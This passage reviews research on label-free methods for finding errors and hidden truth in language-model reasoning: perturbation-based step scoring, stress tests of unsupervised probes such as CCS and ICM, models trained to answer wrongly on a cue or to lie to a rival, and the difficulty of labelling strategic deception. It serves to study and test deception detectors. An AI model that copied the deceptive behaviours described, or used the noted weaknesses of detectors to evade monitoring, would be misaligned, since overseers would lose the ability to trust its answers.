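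*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the internals of the model that wrote the solution and trains on no labels. Wen and colleagues slightly disturb the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input and measure how much the probability of each written token changes. In one trace, two players swap positions and the model wrongly places one of them at "left" midfield. A small disturbance lowered the probability of "left" from 0.77 to 0.70. The probability of the harmless word "At" was much lower at the start, but fell only from 0.252 to 0.248. Wen and colleagues measure sensitivity instead of probability because a low probability can just mean that there were several good ways to phrase something.

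Wen and colleagues tested three models on mathematics and logic, using only responses that contained an error. A GPT model marked the first wrong step, and people agreed with it on 93.9% of the 180 responses they checked. The researchers used these labels only to score their method. When they chose the disturbance that most reduced the probability of the whole response, the most sensitive 10% of steps included the first error in 34% to 45% of responses, compared with 25% to 31% for the best existing method. On harder science questions with two stronger models, their method found the first error in 32% and 36% of responses, compared with 23% and 30% for the best existing method.

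Part of this success could come from other features of the steps that contain errors, such as their length. Each step gets the score of its most sensitive token, so longer steps are more likely to score highly, and they also have more room for mistakes. The competing methods that also use the maximum token score have the same advantage, so length is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Sensitive tokens also tend to be those that carry results into later steps, such as numbers and names. A baseline that picked the steps with the most numbers would show how much this matters.

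Wen and colleagues' method finds steps that could easily have gone differently, whether or not they went wrong. The researchers do not claim that it detects invalid steps. They also looked at responses in which every step was correct but repeated attempts often gave different answers. When the model rewrote each flagged step ten times, the riskiest one went wrong in 19% to 31% of attempts on average, compared with 13% to 23% using the best rival score. The method's scores rank steps within one response and are not comparable between responses, so they can suggest where to look first but not whether the response contains an error. A mistake that the model would repeat every time would probably not stand out.

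## Testing detectors where the truth is known but withheld

A detector that needs no labels is most useful on problems where nobody has labels, but on those problems nobody can see it fail. A useless detector still scores every step, and its scores can look as confident and consistent as those of a good one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure. Its example is a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Users could not check the method on real cases, so they might discover that it was inadequate only when it failed catastrophically.

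Researchers usually test a detector on problems with known answers, hiding the answers while the method runs and then using them to grade it. This is informative only if the test resembles the real problem. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets are too easy in three ways: no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

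The study tested two families of methods. Unsupervised elicitation uses only unlabelled examples of the task. Some of these methods, including CCS and PCA on contrast pairs, read the model's hidden states, while others read its answers. The main answer-based method, bootstrapped prompting, puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples for the next round. The second family, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains on an easier task with known labels, in the hope that the result carries over to the harder task. The easy task here was judging whether one number is larger than another.

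Canavan and colleagues still used labels before grading the detectors. They chose whichever direction of an unsupervised probe gave the higher AUROC, and they read the hidden states at the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K solutions. A user without labels could do neither, so the results for these probes are probably somewhat optimistic.

### A professor's opinion and a statement's politics

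The first test gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. Each version of the test added a cue unrelated to correctness. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. In the others, a randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation or was written in the past or future tense.

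Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor was in the prompt. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the changed tense. Farquhar and colleagues had raised this objection to CCS using Alice's opinion, and the results with the professor show that it applies to a wider range of methods. Laurito and colleagues' proposed fix, normalising within clusters, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA here.

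The second dataset, LIAR, consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Political leaning served as the distraction, so none had to be planted. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. This was still true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for ensembles of PCA probes. Similarly, on comments from news sites, almost every method tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

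The LIAR result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such methods on real text, but it has two possible explanations. A method may have picked out politics even though the model also represented which statements were accurate, in which case a better detector would help. Or the model may have lacked the information to judge accuracy, as is probably true of many of these statements for a model with 8 billion parameters. If such a model represents left-wing statements as more likely to be true, even a method that read those representations perfectly would follow politics.

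### When nearly all the training data are correct

The second test varied the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. As the toy hidden states showed, subtracting the means should remove the information about truth if every answer is the same. CCS and PCA did do significantly worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both did as well as with balanced data or better.

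Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. If the second entry of the toy hidden states, for texts ending in "Yes", is −0.2 after a subtle mistake and −1.8 after a blatant one, subtracting the mean of −1 leaves 0.8 and −0.8, so the solutions still differ along the direction of truth. Correct solutions may vary less along it, which would explain why training only on them works worse.

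This good result is of little use for checking reasoning. Most reasoning steps are valid, so the training data would resemble the case where the probes did badly.

A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, consists of sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. In some of them, the agent downloads and runs a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe does not train on these sequences, so the imbalance cannot affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. A blog summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), notes that performance was already low even with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as length.

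The Ctrl-Z data also contain a shortcut. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A score based only on whether a sequence contained the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, higher than any unsupervised method achieved with unbalanced data. A probe trained to compare numbers is unlikely to have learned this shortcut, but any method trained on the labelled sequences could learn it.

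### Claims with no true answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, for example that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give very high or low scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measure this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

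where G stands for the scores of the GSM8K solutions, P for those of the political opinions, and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. These invented scores show how it works:

| Scores for solutions | Scores for opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 1, half −1 | All 3 | 18% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% relative confidence. If the opinions and solutions have the same average score, a relative confidence of 60% means that the opinions' scores are about 80% as spread out as the solutions'.

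CCS failed as in the last row, by separating the political claims from the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues accept that mixing two such different kinds of text partly caused this. Bootstrapped prompting failed as in the middle row, by treating the opinions like factual questions. According to the blog summary, it marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining many probes

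When truth is not the most prominent feature, it might still be a less prominent one, so Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, using either random weights or the leading PCA directions. In one version, the probes vote. The method adds them one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current total on at least half of the examples. This helps only if truth is what most of the probes have in common. For example, the total will track politics if three probes track politics and only one tracks truth.

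Another version weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy labelled task. The weights are proportional to e^(AUROC/0.1), so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. A third approach trains a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

These combinations sometimes helped. For example, the ensembles of PCA probes avoided tracking politics on LIAR but still tracked toxicity on the news comments. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and a user without labels could not tell whether a new dataset was more like LIAR or the comments.

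### Labels that predict one another

The strongest rival to unsupervised probes ignores the hidden states. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. If the labels all follow a concept that the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. ICM puts the other labelled examples into the prompt and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The score for a whole set of labels is

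U = α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Calling two different answers to the same problem true is a contradiction. Without this second part, a set in which every label is "true" could score very well, since each label would be easy to predict.

Suppose there are four solutions. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum of the log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is −2.04. With α at its starting value of 50, this difference changes the score by 81 points, while a contradictory pair lowers it by only one or two. The penalty alone is therefore weak, but ICM also repairs contradictions directly during its search. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally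 one that lowers it.

The table shows the percent accuracy of models fine-tuned on different labels, with CCS for comparison. The Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and each reference label comes from a single crowdworker.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
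| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

ICM nearly matches training on reference labels and far outperforms CCS, even though CCS used the best layer and direction for each task. Part of ICM's lead may come from fine-tuning the whole model instead of fitting one linear probe.

The GSM8K result is the most relevant to reasoning. Another language model checked each solution's steps against a reference solution, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning was supposed to count as wrong. But each solution was marked only as a whole, so the test does not show whether ICM could identify the faulty step.

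Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and nothing in the model connects the sun with good poetry. It would still have returned a coherent set of labels, presumably based on ordinary ideas of quality, and no one could have told from a high value of U that they were the wrong labels.

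Later work reduces the lead. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that prompting the models with randomly labelled examples was enough to recover 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapped prompting with a ban on contradictions recovered 83% to 100%.

They also found that ground-truth labels leak into the TruthfulQA result. ICM's consistency rule for that dataset forces answers to the same question to share a predicted label whenever they share a true label. Once the model correctly labels one answer false, the rule gives the same label to the question's other false answers, including those where the model's confidence is low.

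When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM on Alpaca with the settings Wen and colleagues had used, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A user without the true labels would not have known to stop at the peak. Other researchers reported similar problems.

Nobody seems to have run the three stress tests on ICM itself. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead, because it produces labels of similar accuracy and takes much less compute. The failures of bootstrapped prompting make it likely that ICM would have trouble too, though ICM's search might avoid some of them.

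### Models trained to give wrong answers

Testing a method with the labels hidden shows whether it finds the truth, but in most such tests the model has not been trained or prompted to answer falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. Bob's error in addition is to make the first digit of the sum one too high, so when the prompt names him, the model accepts 38 + 25 = 73 and rejects 63. The researchers therefore know both the true answer and the one the model has learned to give. They made 96 of these models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

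In the hardest test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between a low and a high reference point it recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers averaged 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe trained and tested on Alice's answers averaged 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

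CCS and PCA each recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. Such methods are attractive mainly because they can also train on questions nobody can label, but when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% and PCA 36%. In both versions, Alice's labels determined which end of the probe's output meant "true".

The choice of layer also mattered. On Bob's prompts, probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The training data cannot prevent this, because the model's answers to Alice's questions are the true ones, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either.

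*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival, so it ranked those conversations almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The hidden states clearly still contained the bit, but the comparison doesn't show why the second probe did better, because it also had about twice as many training examples.

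In a related experiment with another model, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Anyone who could check only the truthful conversations would have had no reason to prefer the second probe.

Models like these can represent a model that has the right answer but doesn't give it. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained with true labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the hidden states contained the right answers. These models are a poor substitute for one that gives a wrong answer by mistake, whose hidden states may not contain the right answer.

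Slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* list similar reservations about these models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The computation behind a natural failure may differ from a simple rule like "if Bob, then err", and a hidden ability may be less prominent in a realistic model than in one built for the test.

### Whether a test case contains deception

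In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that lie detectors are hard to test because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three sources of doubt about such labels.

A false answer may be only a reflex, given without reasoning about what anyone else believes. An opossum misleads a predator this way when it plays dead, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a certain name is probably more like the opossum.

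A model may also be role-playing. In one benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. They suggest that Gemini's beliefs about its identity had changed, in which case it was not lying.

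This last doubt also applies to the professor's answer in Canavan and colleagues' first test. The answer is evidence, so it might reasonably change the model's judgement. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from that change rather than from the methods detecting the wrong feature.

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find none sufficient. Labelling only the cases in which the model writes down its intention to deceive leaves out those in which it deceives without writing this down, which matter most. Training a false belief into a model is also insufficient, because someone still has to check that the model holds it. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test whether it does.

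Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of this difficulty by setting intent aside. They look for statements that the model believes to be false, and they accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly supports it, the model states it once an incentive to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without it. In one test, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. One is lying and the other is honest, but the visible text has the same structure. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, which no detector given only the text could have done. They trained the probe on up to 163,016 labelled transcripts, so it is far from label-free, and they accept that some of the problems Smith and colleagues raise remain.

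### From withheld truth to withheld validity

Most of Smith and colleagues' argument does not apply to the validity of reasoning, because validity does not depend on what the model believes or intends. "So the boxes hold 38 pens" follows from "3 × 12 = 38" whether the model writes it sincerely, in character or by reflex. For arithmetic and formal proofs, researchers can therefore withhold trustworthy, machine-checked labels from the detector without first settling what the model believes. They must finalize the labels before running the detector, unlike Noël, who relabelled some rejected proofs after his detector had passed them.

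Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison can be adapted to reasoning steps. The sentence about 38 pens is valid after "3 × 12 = 38" and invalid after "3 × 12 = 36". Its words, length and position are the same in both traces, so a detector that gives it the same score both times is not detecting validity. Passing this test would not prove that the hidden states add information beyond the text, since a reader with only the text could also compare the sentence with the equation before it.

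The three stress tests can be adapted too. A researcher could add "a reviewer has confirmed this step" to a random half of the steps, or train on data in which 99% of the steps are valid. In place of political opinions, they could use steps that follow only if the reader grants an unstated premise. Such steps are common in ordinary arguments, and may be one reason REVEAL's annotators agreed only modestly about logic. These steps are missing from data that a program can label, so someone would have to add them.

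ICM is harder to adapt because it assumes that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right, while two different next steps can both be valid. The ban on contradictions would have to apply to something else, such as opposite verdicts on the same step.

Labels are also unavailable where a detector would be most useful. No program can decide whether an argument in law or medicine is valid, so anyone who validates a detector on arithmetic and then uses it in those fields is relying on easy-to-hard generalisation. The evidence for this is mixed. Mallen and colleagues' probes generalised fairly well from easy to hard questions of the same kind, but Zhao and colleagues' classifier barely transferred between arithmetic and word problems.

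Researchers could test a detector by training a model to skip a case in its proofs whenever the prompt names Bob. A probe might detect the omission because the model still represents the missing case, but that would not show that the probe can detect a case the model never considered. Also testing the detector on natural mistakes in checkable problems can help show whether it catches errors the model doesn't recognize. For each faulty step, a researcher can ask the model several times, in a fresh prompt, whether the step follows. If the detector flags only the faulty steps that the model then rejects, asking the model again would have caught them without a probe.
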